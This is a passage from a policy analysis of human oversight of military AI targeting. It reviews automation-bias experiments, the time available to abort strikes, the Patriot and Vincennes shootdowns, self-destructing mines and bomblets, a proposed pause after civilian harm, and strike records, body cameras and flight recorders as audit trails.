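The experiment compared the whole package with no AI, so the improvement may come entirely from faster searching and not from the references. The sample of thirty people was also small. Nitzl and colleagues identify ambiguous and contradictory information as a particular weakness of AI in intelligence work. Targeting mistakes often begin with such information.

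Explanations don't always overcome distrust either. In an experiment on AI that evaluates people's work, Abel found that workers considered it less fair, less transparent and worse at recognising quality than a human evaluator. Having the algorithm explicitly apply human criteria did not reduce these negative effects. The workers were being judged by AI, whereas the Israeli personnel were using it to judge someone else. Still, the contrast suggests that knowing a machine's criteria may build less trust than seeing the evidence in a particular case. The trust of the person being judged doesn't matter for protecting civilians, because people like Christo are not shown their scores.

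### Why the experiments disagree

The military experiments appear to support different conclusions: that soldiers distrust machines, that cadets are mostly well calibrated, and that AI advice makes no difference. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers asked people to do and how they measured it.

| Experiment | Participants | Explanations tested? | Outcome measured | Main result |
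|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | Yes, as added detail about the intelligence | Willingness to approve strikes | Less willingness with AI intelligence; added detail removed the gap |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 US cadets, 702 members of the public | No | Switches after right or wrong advice | Cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as the public |
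| Dobos and colleagues | 81 Australian trainee officers | No, only object labels | Correct decisions to shoot or hold fire | Labels had no detectable effect |
| Nitzl and colleagues | 30 people doing an intelligence task | Not separately | Quality of assessments | Better with AI tools |

One difference is the order of judgement. At West Point, participants gave their own answer before they received any advice, which probably reduced automation bias because people tend to stick to an answer they have given. The Australian gunners could watch the stranger for themselves while the labels were on the screen. In a targeting cell, the machine often judges first, because it is used to propose people and buildings that no analyst was looking at. Lehner and Yeo's simulation supported letting the person judge first. The West Point results are consistent with that, but no condition in the experiment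 reversed the order.

High stakes seem to make people more wary of software. The Israeli participants became more averse to it as the expected collateral damage rose, and Shereshevsky cites wider research in which people rely less on machines when the risks are high. This would explain why a study of dull, low-stakes tasks can find heavy reliance on software while a study of strikes finds the reverse. If the pattern holds in war, it offers civilians some protection, because soldiers would be most sceptical of the software when a mistake would kill the most people. An explanation that removed this scepticism would also remove the protection, unless it led soldiers to doubt the specific targets that warranted doubt.

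Time pressure could increase or reduce reliance on AI. A rushed analyst may accept a score for lack of time to question it, while a gunner watching a stranger approach may have no attention to spare for labels. The German participants worked against a clock and did better with AI, but they had 30 minutes, ten times as long as the analyst had to check Christo's score. The West Point task allowed only seconds for the first look, and the advice came afterwards. Comparing these studies can't isolate the effect of time, because they also differ in almost everything else.

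Two kinds of expertise are easy to confuse, and one is knowledge of AI. Horowitz and Kahn studied its effect in their earlier survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, which supplied the comparison group for the West Point study. People who knew a little about AI were more prone to automation bias than those who knew almost nothing, and the bias weakened again at higher levels of knowledge. A short introductory course could therefore make operators more prone to it. The cadets knew more about AI than the public and were also more sceptical of it. On balance they disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the public agreed.

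The other kind is expertise in the task itself, such as reading a dialect or recognising a rifle in poor footage, which lets people notice when a particular recommendation is wrong. In the West Point data, neither knowledge of AI nor practice scores predicted who would follow wrong advice once the analysis controlled for each person's group, though the test may have been too small to detect either effect. Even so, an army that can afford only one remedy should probably hire people with task expertise, such as translators, before it pays for AI training.

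The accuracy of the advice may matter even more. Lyell and Coiera's 2016 review, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people make more automation bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Half of the advice at West Point was wrong, whereas an army would hope to buy a system that is right 95% of the time. Its operators would see far fewer wrong recommendations, but they might accept a larger share of them.

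An invented example shows how the two effects combine. If a system makes 500 mistakes in 1,000 recommendations and users accept 8% of those mistakes, 40 wrong strikes go ahead. If a better system makes 50 mistakes and users accept 60% of them, 30 wrong strikes go ahead. The better system causes fewer wrong strikes, but its users stop only 40% of its mistakes, compared with 92% for the first system. A force that used the West Point figure to predict how well its officers would supervise the better system would be badly wrong.

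### From a laboratory to a targeting cell

The West Point cadets finished the whole survey in a median of 12 minutes, and the Australian trainees watched about four minutes of video. Automation bias often comes from habit, and short experiments give people little time to form one. Neither study could show how closely people attend to the three-hundredth recommendation of a shift, or to recommendations in the third month of a war in which the software has nearly always seemed right.

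Participants also know that researchers are watching, which probably makes them more careful than usual. Knowing that nobody will die could make them either more casual about approving a strike or more willing to refuse one, since a refusal in the laboratory doesn't leave an enemy rocket crew free to fire. In the Israeli study, a desire for revenge went with higher approval, and that desire is likely to be stronger after a real attack on one's own unit.

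In an army, an individual's trust in the machine may not decide whether a recommendation is followed. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standing procedures tell personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting mistakes come from senior decisions, not the operator's bias. An officer may doubt a recommendation and approve it anyway because the commander expects 80 approvals by nightfall. Experiments on individuals almost entirely miss this pressure from the organization, and Kahn and colleagues propose team-based experiments to study it. Neither the West Point nor the Australian experiment varied whether a superior or an investigator would later review the decisions, so neither tests whether an audit trail makes people more careful.

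These experiments mostly don't measure harm to civilians. The West Point task included only friendly and enemy military aircraft, with no airliners. Each decision in the Australian clips concerned one visible stranger, so participants never had to weigh hitting a correct target against harming people nearby. The Israeli scenarios did vary collateral damage, and they come closest to the proportionality judgements that commanders make. But participants may refuse a strike to protect civilians or because they dislike the software, and a count of approvals doesn't show which.

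The experimenters also fixed the number of recommendations each participant saw, so they could not test whether commanders would order more strikes if their decisions improved.

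## Test and accident records on stopping weapons in time

Evidence on kill-switches comes from accident inquiries, weapons tests and combat reports, because none of the experiments let participants call off an attack they had already approved. Most of this evidence concerns older weapons without modern AI, but their crews also had to notice a mistake and act on it before impact.

"Stopping" can mean aborting one attack, disabling a system or suspending a whole programme. The termination clauses in the Senate bills mostly concern the first two.

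| | Who can do it | What they must notice first | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abort one attack | The crew or the officer directing the strike | Civilians near this target, or a wrong target | Usually seconds or minutes |
| Disable a system | The unit's commander or a higher headquarters | That the system itself is at fault and may err again | Until its next mistake |
| Suspend a programme | Senior commanders, ministers or legislators | Grave harm, and signs that the system contributed to it | Days or months, while the campaign continues |

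### The time budget for an abort

An abort has four steps. Someone detects the problem, someone decides to stop, the command reaches the weapon, and the weapon responds. If these steps take *t₁*, *t₂*, *t₃* and *t₄* seconds, the abort succeeds only if

*t₁* + *t₂* + *t₃* + *t₄* < *T*,

where *T* is the time from the first visible sign of trouble to impact. Suppose a motorcycle comes into view 20 seconds before a missile lands. The crew takes 4 seconds to notice it, 3 to decide and 1 to send the command, and the missile needs 6 to steer clear. That adds up to 14 seconds, so the riders survive. If an analyst elsewhere spots the motorcycle and needs another 10 seconds to reach the crew, the total is 24 seconds and the missile hits.

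These numbers are invented, but a real crew faced a similar situation near Shaddadi in Syria on 9 September 2015. An unmanned Coalition aircraft had already released its weapon at an Islamic State checkpoint when a motorcycle approached. The crew steered the weapon into an empty field nearby, according to a US Department of Defense account in the BBC's *How "shift cold" works*. The military calls this diversion "shift cold", and it requires a weapon that the crew can steer after release. Just Security describes a typical case in which the pilot checks the area before release and drone video then shows civilians entering it.

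An Israeli military video from Gaza appears to show another diversion. TheBlaze's *Israeli Missile Diverted Seconds to Impact* (2014) reports that the missile was heading for a suspected militant when the crew saw civilians entering the area. Both accounts come from the forces that fired, which have good reason to publicise their successes. They show that an abort can spare civilians, but not how often it does. To estimate that, researchers would also need records of strikes in which civilians appeared after release and the weapon hit them anyway. Hathaway and Khan found such deaths in the American files.

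In the Kabul strike of August 2021, the missile was already in flight when the CIA realised that civilians were in the area, possibly including children in the car. The agency warned the military seconds before impact, according to a CNN report summarised in Newser's *CIA Warned About Civilians Seconds Before Drone Hit* (2021). The CIA had detected the error, but too little time remained for the other three steps. A better stop button would not have saved the ten people who died, though they might have lived if the CIA had looked earlier or its analysts could have reached the drone crew faster.

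Splitting the steps of a strike between people can also prevent an abort before launch. The Los Angeles Times' *Multiple missteps led to drone killing U.S. troops in Afghanistan* describes an intelligence analyst in Indiana who watched a drone's video to help prevent mistakes. The analyst noticed that the figures on the screen were firing away from the Marines under attack, but had no authority to stop the strike. Marines at a patrol base 12 miles from the firefight decided whether to call in a missile, and they issued an order 31 seconds after the pilot reported muzzle flashes. The strike killed American troops.

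AI could slow the first step. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which a system selects a target from faulty sensor data and the operator cannot override it in time, and attributes this risk to opacity. An explanation would help only if reading it took less time than it saved.

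The time budget also suggests a way to test the "practical ability" to stop a weapon that Gillibrand's bill would require. A developer could time all four steps with ordinary crews and compare the total with the weapon's flight time. Showing that the button works would test only the last two steps.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On the night of 22–23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the radar display showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight at the battery. The crew fired after the Patriot sent the aircraft a coded query that friendly aircraft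 answer automatically and received no reply.

The crew launched the missile themselves, so they could have held fire. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and the training focused on recognising generic threats, not false alarms.

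The information in front of the crew also supported the mistake. Programmers had based the criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles on the many types available worldwide, not on the known Iraqi threat, so a Tornado descending to land met them. Its transponder had a fault that the airmen didn't know about. MIT Technology Review explains that a Patriot control station displays the computers' conclusions as icons. An icon doesn't show how broad the criteria behind it are. An explanation that listed the criteria might have made the crew doubt the identification, if they had known Iraq's weapons well enough to see the problem.

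Patriot missiles shot down a second friendly aircraft in the same campaign, killing one more person. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic, a design suited to heavy missile attacks. But in 30 days of war, Patriot units engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

The board estimated that the 60 or so Patriot units in the field could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If there were two million such occasions, the two shootdowns amount to one fatal mistake per million. If one counts only the nine missiles and the two aircraft, 2 of the 11 targets were friendly. Both error rates are correct, so a rule that sets a maximum error rate has to specify which one it limits.

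These shootdowns killed aircrew, not civilians, but they are relevant because an airliner's passengers could depend on the same kind of classification and a decision made in the same minute, as those on the Iranian airliner did in 1988. The British board had the flight recorder, the wreckage and witness statements from both countries, far more evidence than most inquiries into civilian deaths have.

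The operators had the power to hold fire, but the airmen still died. The investigators did not blame the operators, who therefore did not become a moral crumple zone. US Central Command concluded that they had fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed the rules, according to the US Department of Defense's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry found faults in the criteria, training, communications and aircraft routes.

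Fixing or disabling the system after the first shootdown would also have been difficult. Patriot classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and the other aircraft as a ballistic missile, so narrowing the criteria for anti-radiation missiles would not have protected the other aircraft. Commanders could have shut down the batteries, but this would have left troops without a defence that, according to the board, stopped at least eight of the nine missiles. The board instead recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft, better identification equipment and more operator control.

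### When contact is lost

The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, because its own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The Ministry of Defence inquiry judged that a wider picture of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise the Tornado as friendly. Poor communications may also have contributed to the crew's difficulty in obtaining a set of identification codes. They made a mistake harder to notice, but the battery could still fire in self-defence.

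That crew could at least decide for themselves. Once an autonomous weapon is out of radio range, or an enemy jams its link, it can only follow a default that someone chose in advance.

If the default is to continue, jamming doesn't protect the target, but nobody can respond if civilians appear later. If the default is to return, those civilians are safe from this attack, but an enemy could protect a headquarters with a jammer, and only a recoverable aircraft can return. A missile could instead destroy itself in flight, though its debris or explosive could land on people far from the target.

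Suppose a force launches 100 weapons and loses contact with 20, and civilians have since arrived at the target of one of those 20. If the 20 weapons continue, one hits the civilians. Having them return spares the civilians but also gives up 19 attacks on targets where nothing has changed. A commander who cares about civilians may still prefer that the weapons continue, especially if the enemy learns to jam the links to 80 weapons instead of 20. The force loses less by having weapons return when it can check the targets and try again the next day, so returning suits fixed targets better than moving ones.

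### Self-destructing mines and bomblets

Self-destruct mechanisms have a longer record in mines and cluster munitions. The closest precedent for a mandatory off-switch is the United Nations' *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines* (1996), known as Amended Protocol II to the UN weapons convention. It entered into force in December 1998 and has 107 parties.

The United Nations text covers anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance. No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine also needs a backup that deactivates it, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days. Out of 10,000 mines, up to 1,000 could therefore remain after 30 days, but only ten could still work after 120. If 1,000 did remain, the backup would have to disable 99% of them.

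The protocol sets a numerical standard that weapons must meet, which most of the Senate bills do not. It also requires forces to record the estimated location of scattered mines, along with their type, number, date and self-destruct period. Clearance teams can use this audit trail to find the mines, which can save lives directly.

Two investigations compared claims about self-destruct mechanisms with field results. *Military Operations* (GAO, 2002), from the audit office of the US Congress, examined American scatterable mines in the 1991 Gulf War. *M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) studied an Israeli cluster bomblet that many governments considered the most reliable available. The bomblet has an impact fuze and a backup that should destroy it if the fuze fails.

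| Weapon | Claimed or assumed failure rate | What investigators found |
|---|---|---|
| US scatterable mines, 1991 | 0.01%, or about 12 of 118,000 mines | 1,977 duds in one of seven sectors of Kuwait |
| US anti-tank mines fired by artillery | 0.01% | Over 7% or over 10%, depending on the fuze, in an army study from 2000 |
| M85 bomblets, Iraq, 2003 | 0.74% | About 4–8%, from a disposal expert's recollection |
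| M85 bomblets, Lebanon, 2006 | Under 1% | At least 9.6%, 11.5% and 12.2% at three sites |

The Gulf War figure is more than 160 times the claimed number, although it comes from only one sector. The US Department of Defense objected that the audit contained factual inaccuracies. Some caution is justified because the clearance company reported 746 duds of one type of anti-tank mine, while US forces said they had fired only 432 of these mines. Either the company misidentified some or the firing records were incomplete. But the department gave GAO no alternative count, and the army's own field manual stated that 2% to 5% of scatterable mines fail to self-destruct as intended.

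The same mines might still have met the UN standard, which didn't exist in 1991. The duds found in that one sector were about 1.7% of all the mines used, and the standard allows up to 10% to fail to self-destruct. Nobody knows how many duds lay elsewhere, or how many of those in Kuwait could still work as mines. Mines can therefore meet the legal standard and still leave thousands of explosive objects that people have to avoid.

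For the M85, King and colleagues relied on careful searches of individual strike sites. They excluded bomblets from shells that had failed to open properly, which lowered the measured failure rates. They learned of the sites through reports of unexploded bomblets, and this may have raised the rates. They did not present the three results as an average for the whole war, but each is at least about ten times the claimed maximum.

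Tests had missed much of the problem because testers usually fired onto hard ground, which sets off the impact fuze, so the self-destruct mechanism rarely has to work. In combat, some bomblets suffered damage that prevented them from arming, which disabled both fuzes. If two independent mechanisms each fail 5% of the time, both fail in only 0.25% of cases. But if one broken part disables both in 5% of cases, the backup can't bring the failure rate below 5%. The failure rates of mechanical fuzes can't be used to predict how often software will fail, but an autonomous weapon has the same weakness if its stop function relies on the processor or power supply that has just failed.

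Some sources also made the M85 look safer by quoting a "hazardous dud rate" of 0.06%, which excluded bomblets that had not armed. King and colleagues report tests in which forces like those of rough handling armed such bomblets and set them off.

The M85 still failed less often than the older American bomblets Israel used in Lebanon, which had no self-destruct mechanism. King and colleagues warn that age, storage or manufacturing might explain some of the difference. An off-switch that is much less reliable than its maker claims can still prevent deaths, provided armies do not use the claimed reliability to justify firing many more bomblets.

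Israel fired an estimated four million bomblets of all types into southern Lebanon, so even a 1% failure rate would have left about 40,000 duds. In its notice for the 2025 re-release of *M85* (2007), Norwegian People's Aid rejected claims that newer self-destruct mechanisms have solved the problem. By then, Lithuania had withdrawn from the treaty that bans cluster munitions, and other European governments were considering withdrawing.

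Even a perfect self-destruct mechanism does not protect anyone before its timer runs out. American scatterable mines can stay active for four hours, 48 hours or 15 days. In March 2026 Iranian state media published pictures of what appeared to be American anti-tank mines near Shiraz, and the news agency Tasnim reported that they had killed several people, according to The War Zone. CBS News could not verify the images, and US Central Command declined to comment. Human Rights Watch asked Hegseth in a letter, *US use of air-dropped landmine systems in Iran* (2026), whether US forces had used such mines, how they guarded against malfunctions and whether they had warned civilians. A memo Hegseth had signed left limits on landmine use to case-by-case decisions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

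### An automatic pause after grave harm

In *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), Brian Hudson proposes a rule triggered by civilian harm, unlike a timer, which runs out whether or not the weapon has harmed anyone. If there were credible evidence of grave civilian harm, the military would have to suspend the AI system involved from comparable missions. An independent review would then examine the data and the approval process, and the government would have to explain the system's role in public.

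Hudson borrows the idea from software engineering, where a team with an "error budget" stops releasing new versions once failures exceed an agreed level. Such a team normally keeps the existing service running, though, while Hudson's rule would take the existing system out of use. A closer precedent is the duty, under the rule on precautions, to cancel or suspend an attack. Hudson's rule would extend that idea from a single attack to the system used in many attacks. Hudson notes that the Red Cross has recommended retesting or suspending military AI when doubts arise about its safety, reliability or legality.

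The main military objection to a pause is that, if AI makes attacks more precise as claimed, commanders would have to return to methods that kill more civilians per strike. A pause could expose their own troops to attack, as shutting down the Patriot batteries would have done. It could also be very disruptive, since Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran, according to Hudson. An enemy could even try to trigger a pause by fabricating evidence or placing civilians near military targets.

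The objection is reasonable, but its strength depends on how many strikes continue during the pause. Suppose a force using AI carries out 100 strikes a day and kills 0.4 civilians per strike, or 40 a day. Without AI, it kills 0.6 per strike. If the pause cuts the number of strikes to 50 a day, daily deaths fall to 30, but if the force still carries out 80, they rise to 48. A pause is therefore most likely to save lives when the software had greatly increased the number of strikes, unless the force carries out the postponed strikes later.

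A pause could also encourage prevention, because senior commanders, who control staffing and pace, would have a reason to fix known faults before a disaster happened and they lost use of the system. They would also have a reason to deny that a disaster had happened, so the rule could make casualty counts less accurate if the military decided which evidence was credible. An outside body could judge the evidence instead, using a standard such as Airwars' "fair" grade. A single grave incident would not show that the system was at fault, but the pause would give investigators time to find out.

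The trigger for a pause would have to work quickly. If it depended on an official finding, the campaign could end before the pause began. Four months after the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, the Pentagon had still not published a final conclusion.

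## What strike records and recording devices have changed

Taking a system out of use gives investigators time, but they also need records that show what the software and its users did. Such records can save lives if people take more care because they expect someone to read the log, as in the deterrence model, or if a force finds a fault in old logs and fixes it before the next strike. Trials of police body cameras mainly test whether recording makes people more careful, while strike files and flight recorders provide better evidence on whether organisations learn from past faults.

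### What the record must hold

Investigators can't simply run the software again after a strike, because an update may have changed the model and new data may have replaced the old. The table shows what a full record would hold for Christo, from Airwars' fictional strike.

| Item | Entry in Christo's case | What investigators can't establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Software version and settings | The profiling model in use that day, with its threshold of seven | Which other strikes share the fault, and whether an update removed it |
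| Input data and its age | Phone records, the original text message, its translation | Whether the software erred or worked correctly from bad data |
| Output and confidence | Seven out of ten | Whether the analyst followed the software or overruled it |
| What the analyst saw | The posts, calls and journeys that appeared on the screen | Whether a warning sign reached a person or stayed in a database |
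| Time spent | Three minutes, with some evidence unopened | Whether a proper check was possible |
| Changes | Any edit to the score, the location or the list of protected sites | Who introduced an error, and when |
| Approvals and refusals | Names, times and reasons | Who had authority, and how often people say no |

The age of the data can matter as much as its content. *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes*, a New York Times investigation (Khan, 2021), describes strikes that killed at least 10 civilians in the Syrian town of Tabaqa in March 2017. Two of the targets were supposed Islamic State headquarters, and the intelligence for each came from a single report that was months old. The strikes went as planned, so a log of coordinates, weapons and approvals would have shown no errors.

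Users of Palantir's tool for finding schools and hospitals near a target choose the search radius, the data sets and the number of checks, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. One of those data sets, the global list of sites that forces must not strike, can be out of date. A log entry reading "no civilian sites found" therefore means little unless it also gives the search radius and the date of each data set.

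Saved video does not show what a strike team noticed. In February 2017 an American aircraft hit a car in western Mosul that the team had mistaken for a car bomb. A family was using it to flee the fighting, and seven civilians died. The video showed people standing on the pavement beside the car, but nobody mentioned them in the chat before the strike. Without a record of what each team member was looking at, investigators can't tell whether the team overlooked them or saw them and said nothing.

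Rejected nominations are easy to leave out of the records because no strike follows and nobody complains. Suppose a system nominates 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong, and officers reject 60 of the wrong ones and 140 of the right ones. They approve 800, of which 40 are wrong. The software is wrong 10% of the time, but a log of approvals alone would show an error rate of 5%, and a commander might conclude that the software needs less checking. Without the officers, there would be 100 wrong strikes instead of 40. To discover the software's real error rate, someone would have to keep the rejected nominations and investigate a sample of them.

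### The tapes from the USS Vincennes

The warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 had a combat system, Aegis, that recorded the position, height and identification signals of the aircraft it tracked. According to the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), engineers could use the system's tapes to reconstruct every "button action" at the command consoles and the information available on each console.

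The crew had reported an Iranian F-14 fighter descending and gaining speed as it approached. The tapes showed an airliner that climbed steadily from take-off until the missiles hit it. The airliner was inside its assigned corridor and was not sending the military identification code that the crew had attributed to it. The code may have come from another aircraft, since an operator had aimed the identification device at the airfield and its range setting did not follow the airliner automatically.

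The reports of a descent were harder to explain, because the petty officer who made them had a display that should have shown the aircraft climbing. Investigators called in a psychiatrist and a physiologist. The commander of US Central Command thought the most reasonable explanation was that stress and fatigue had led the petty officer to reject data that did not fit his belief that an F-14 was attacking. The officer who advised the captain on air threats could see the same information but passed on the reports without checking them.

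The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* points to the system's design as a cause. The captain asked about the aircraft by its track number, which the computer had since reassigned to an American jet. The crew answered that this track was descending, which was true of the jet. The remedy depends on the cause, because training people to cope with stress would not stop a computer from reusing track numbers during an engagement.

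The tapes also couldn't show how much the mistake mattered. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought the correct altitude probably wouldn't have changed the captain's decision, but the commander of Central Command thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal".

The chairman stressed that the Aegis combat system could not identify types of aircraft. It supplied height, speed and signals, from which the crew had to work out what was approaching. This and the data contradict Kahn and colleagues' claim that the system had identified the airliner as civilian and that the crew rejected its output. The disaster is therefore weak evidence that people ignore a machine's correct advice, and better evidence that they can misread correct data.

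The inquiry led to specific proposals. The ship's large screens could not show altitude in real time, and the chairman recommended looking for a way to add "ascending" or "descending" to them. Under a standing instruction, crews labelled every aircraft coming from Iran as an assumed enemy, so each airliner leaving Bandar Abbas was under suspicion before anyone on the ship made a mistake. Central Command's commander said he would have that instruction corrected. Both changes could plausibly protect later flights, but whether they did can't be measured from a single disaster.

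### More than 1,300 assessments and few lessons

The air war against Islamic State left a much larger body of records. The New York Times obtained 1,311 of at least 2,866 military assessments of reported civilian casualties from air strikes in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018. It began requesting them in March 2017 and later sued for them. The military had judged the reported casualties credible in 216 of the 1,311 assessments, about one in six.

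No file contained a finding of wrongdoing, but other gaps matter more for preventing civilian harm. Assessors rarely documented root causes or lessons, and they interviewed survivors or witnesses in only two cases. They recommended a full investigation in fewer than 12% of the credible cases. According to Khan, officials admitted they had not analysed the assessments together to look for patterns.

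Such an analysis would have gone wrong if it had relied on the files alone. The military recorded misidentification in only 4% of cases. The reporters found that it was a major factor in 17% of incidents at the sites they visited, and those incidents accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries there. The reporters could reach only some sites, so 17% is not an estimate for the whole campaign. But a force that believed the 4% figure might conclude that helping analysts identify targets would prevent few deaths or injuries.

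The files are also relevant to kill-switches. In more than half of the credible cases, one or two civilians entered the target area after the weapon was on its way and were killed. A wider camera view or a second drone might have revealed many of them in time to abort the strike. Such deaths continued anyway, amid a shortage of surveillance aircraft and an intense pace of battle.

Even a thorough review could find errors in a strike without leading to any change. In November 2016 a task force bombed what it believed was an explosives factory near Raqqa. Operators had seen white bags there and, after the first strike, what looked like secondary explosions. Reviewers found no explosive material in the images. The apparent explosions were reflections from a nearby building, and six months of imagery suggested that the factory was a cotton gin. The military still recommended no further investigation,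 and the task force continued to call the gin a legitimate target.

Congress had meanwhile ordered an independent review, *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures* (McNerney, Tarini and colleagues, 2022). A RAND team interviewed more than 80 people, including officials, military operators and staff of aid and human rights groups, and examined assessments, investigations and strike data. The team found that commands usually treated each investigation as a separate event, that people involved in a strike often never saw the results, and that forces could not always reconstruct what had happened in an operation. It concluded that neither assessments nor investigations enabled the force to learn.

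McNerney told Army Times (2022) that the Pentagon's data management was a "hot mess", with spreadsheets scattered across shared drives. According to the investigative journalism network GIJN, reviewers abandoned a report of 30 deaths in the Mosul neighbourhood of Siha because they couldn't find the place, which Google Maps listed as "Sihah".

A 2010 study and a 2018 Joint Staff review had already found that investigations varied widely in detail. One researcher on the 2018 review told Khan that its final report left out almost everything he had found by analysing the files as a group.

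### A programme to turn reviews into prevention

Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered a plan to reduce civilian harm within six weeks of the first New York Times article. Just Security describes the plan as a response to reporting on botched strikes and to pressure from civil society. Publication was probably not the only cause, since the Pentagon had begun work on a civilian-harm policy in January 2020 and RAND had finished its research in February 2021. Still, the military had kept the same files in its archive for years without producing anything similar.

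The plan, issued in August 2022, contained 133 actions to complete by the end of September 2025. Under the plan, assessment cells in each command would record incidents in a standard form in a shared database. Analysts at a new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence would look for patterns, and commands would build the lessons into planning and training. "Red teams" would challenge the identification of targets before a strike, to counter people's tendency to see what they expect. The military assigned around 200 people to the work, according to ProPublica.

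The DoD Inspector General found that by February 2025 the department had mostly completed more than half of the plan's 11 objectives but had fully achieved none. It had updated its targeting doctrine and revived a school for red teams, but test users found the database unusable, and only a few commands had practised using their assessment cells.

The Joint Staff had also not defined how certain an officer must be before treating a target as positively identified. Without that standard, an investigator who finds a score of seven in even a perfect audit trail can't say whether seven was enough.

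Nobody knows whether the programme saved lives while it ran. In 2024 the audit office of the US Congress reported that the Pentagon had no performance measures for the plan, and that some officials did not know what would count as improvement. The office recommended setting goals and measures, but the Pentagon did not agree.

Parts of the programme stopped before any formal decision to end it. In February 2025 the acting head of policy and the army secretary each proposed eliminating or greatly reducing the centre. By March 2025 one command had given up most of its civilian-harm staff and functions. By April 2026 Hegseth had not announced a decision, but the army had stopped its work on civilian harm, including red-team training. Stars and Stripes (2025) reported that the cuts were part of a wider move to loosen protections so that commanders could concentrate on "lethality".

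Federal law still requires the centre, and only Congress can close it. Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) suggests that the backlash may lead to a partial restoration. But support within the military has not been uniform. One expert at a roundtable summarised in *Minimizing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict* (Greenberg, 2024) said that generals often consider such work obviously important, while tactical commanders may misunderstand it as a restriction.

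*From Promise to Peril* (Thompson, Beckerle and Moffett, 2026) argues that the reversal has contributed to more civilian casualties, citing strikes including the one on the school in Minab. Officials at the Joint Staff and the commands had warned the inspector general of the same risk. The argument is plausible because the cuts removed people whose job was to catch mistaken targets.

The official totals can't confirm the programme's effect. The Pentagon acknowledged killing 153 civilians in 2025, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026), a count that excludes its strikes on boats. The Pentagon's 2019 figures for Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria and Somalia, from before the programme existed, add up to 132. By the end of 2025 the military had fewer people to assess reports, so the later figure may miss more deaths. Even an accurate count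 would not isolate the programme's effect, because the wars were different and the administration relaxed other restraints when it cut the programme.

### Body cameras on police officers

A randomised trial can separate the effect of recording from other changes, and police forces have run many such trials of body-worn cameras. An early one in Rialto, California, raised high hopes. *The Effect of Police Body-Worn Cameras on Use of Force and Citizens' Complaints Against the Police* (Ariel, Farrar and Sutherland, 2015) found that officers used force about twice as often on shifts without cameras as on shifts with them.

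The trial in Washington, D.C., was much larger, covering 2,224 officers. *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras* (Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock, 2019) compared officers randomly assigned to wear a camera with officers who went without. The cameras had very small and statistically insignificant effects on the use of force, complaints and court outcomes.

The result suggests that keeping a log may not make people more careful. A camera doesn't make misconduct much more likely to be detected if supervisors rarely watch the footage or usually accept the officer's account. Officers also make some decisions to use force too quickly to weigh the consequences.

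The trial has limits that matter for audit trails. Officers without cameras often worked alongside officers who had them, so they may have behaved as if they were being recorded too, which would hide part of the cameras' effect. The comparison also can't detect whether the department as a whole learned from its footage. If it had used the footage to improve training for everyone, both groups would have benefited equally and the measured effect would still have been zero.

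Later reviews are consistent with a modest benefit. *Body-worn cameras' effects on police officers and citizen behavior* (Lum, Koper, Wilson and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 30 studies and found no consistent effect on the use of force, though complaints fell. Complaints may have fallen because policing improved, or only because people complain less when they know a video exists. *Body-Worn Cameras in Policing* (Williams, Weil and colleagues, 2021) estimated that cameras reduce the use of force by nearly 10%.

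Officers' control over the camera may explain some of the disagreement. In a comparison of ten trials, Ariel, Sutherland and colleagues (2016) found that use of force fell by 37% where officers followed the rule to record every encounter from the start. Where officers chose when to switch the camera on, use of force was 71% higher than among officers without cameras. The researchers did not randomly assign compliance with the rule, so the groups that complied may have differed in other ways. Even so, when people can choose what to record, the record will probably protect them more than it restrains them.

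### Flight recorders

Aviation is the field best known for learning from recordings, and two crashes in the 1990s show how much this depends on what the recorder stores. In 1991 a United Airlines Boeing 737 crashed near Colorado Springs, killing all 25 people on board. Its recorder held only a few measurements, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent American accident investigator, could not establish the cause. In 1994 a USAir 737 crashed near Pittsburgh, killing 132 people. Its recorder held more data, but not the rudder's position.

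The NTSB needed more than four years to conclude that a valve had most likely jammed and moved the rudder opposite to the pilot's command. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, then ordered a redesigned rudder system for the 737. It had already required recorders to store many more measurements. If the recorder in the first crash had stored the rudder's position, investigators might have found the fault before the second crash.

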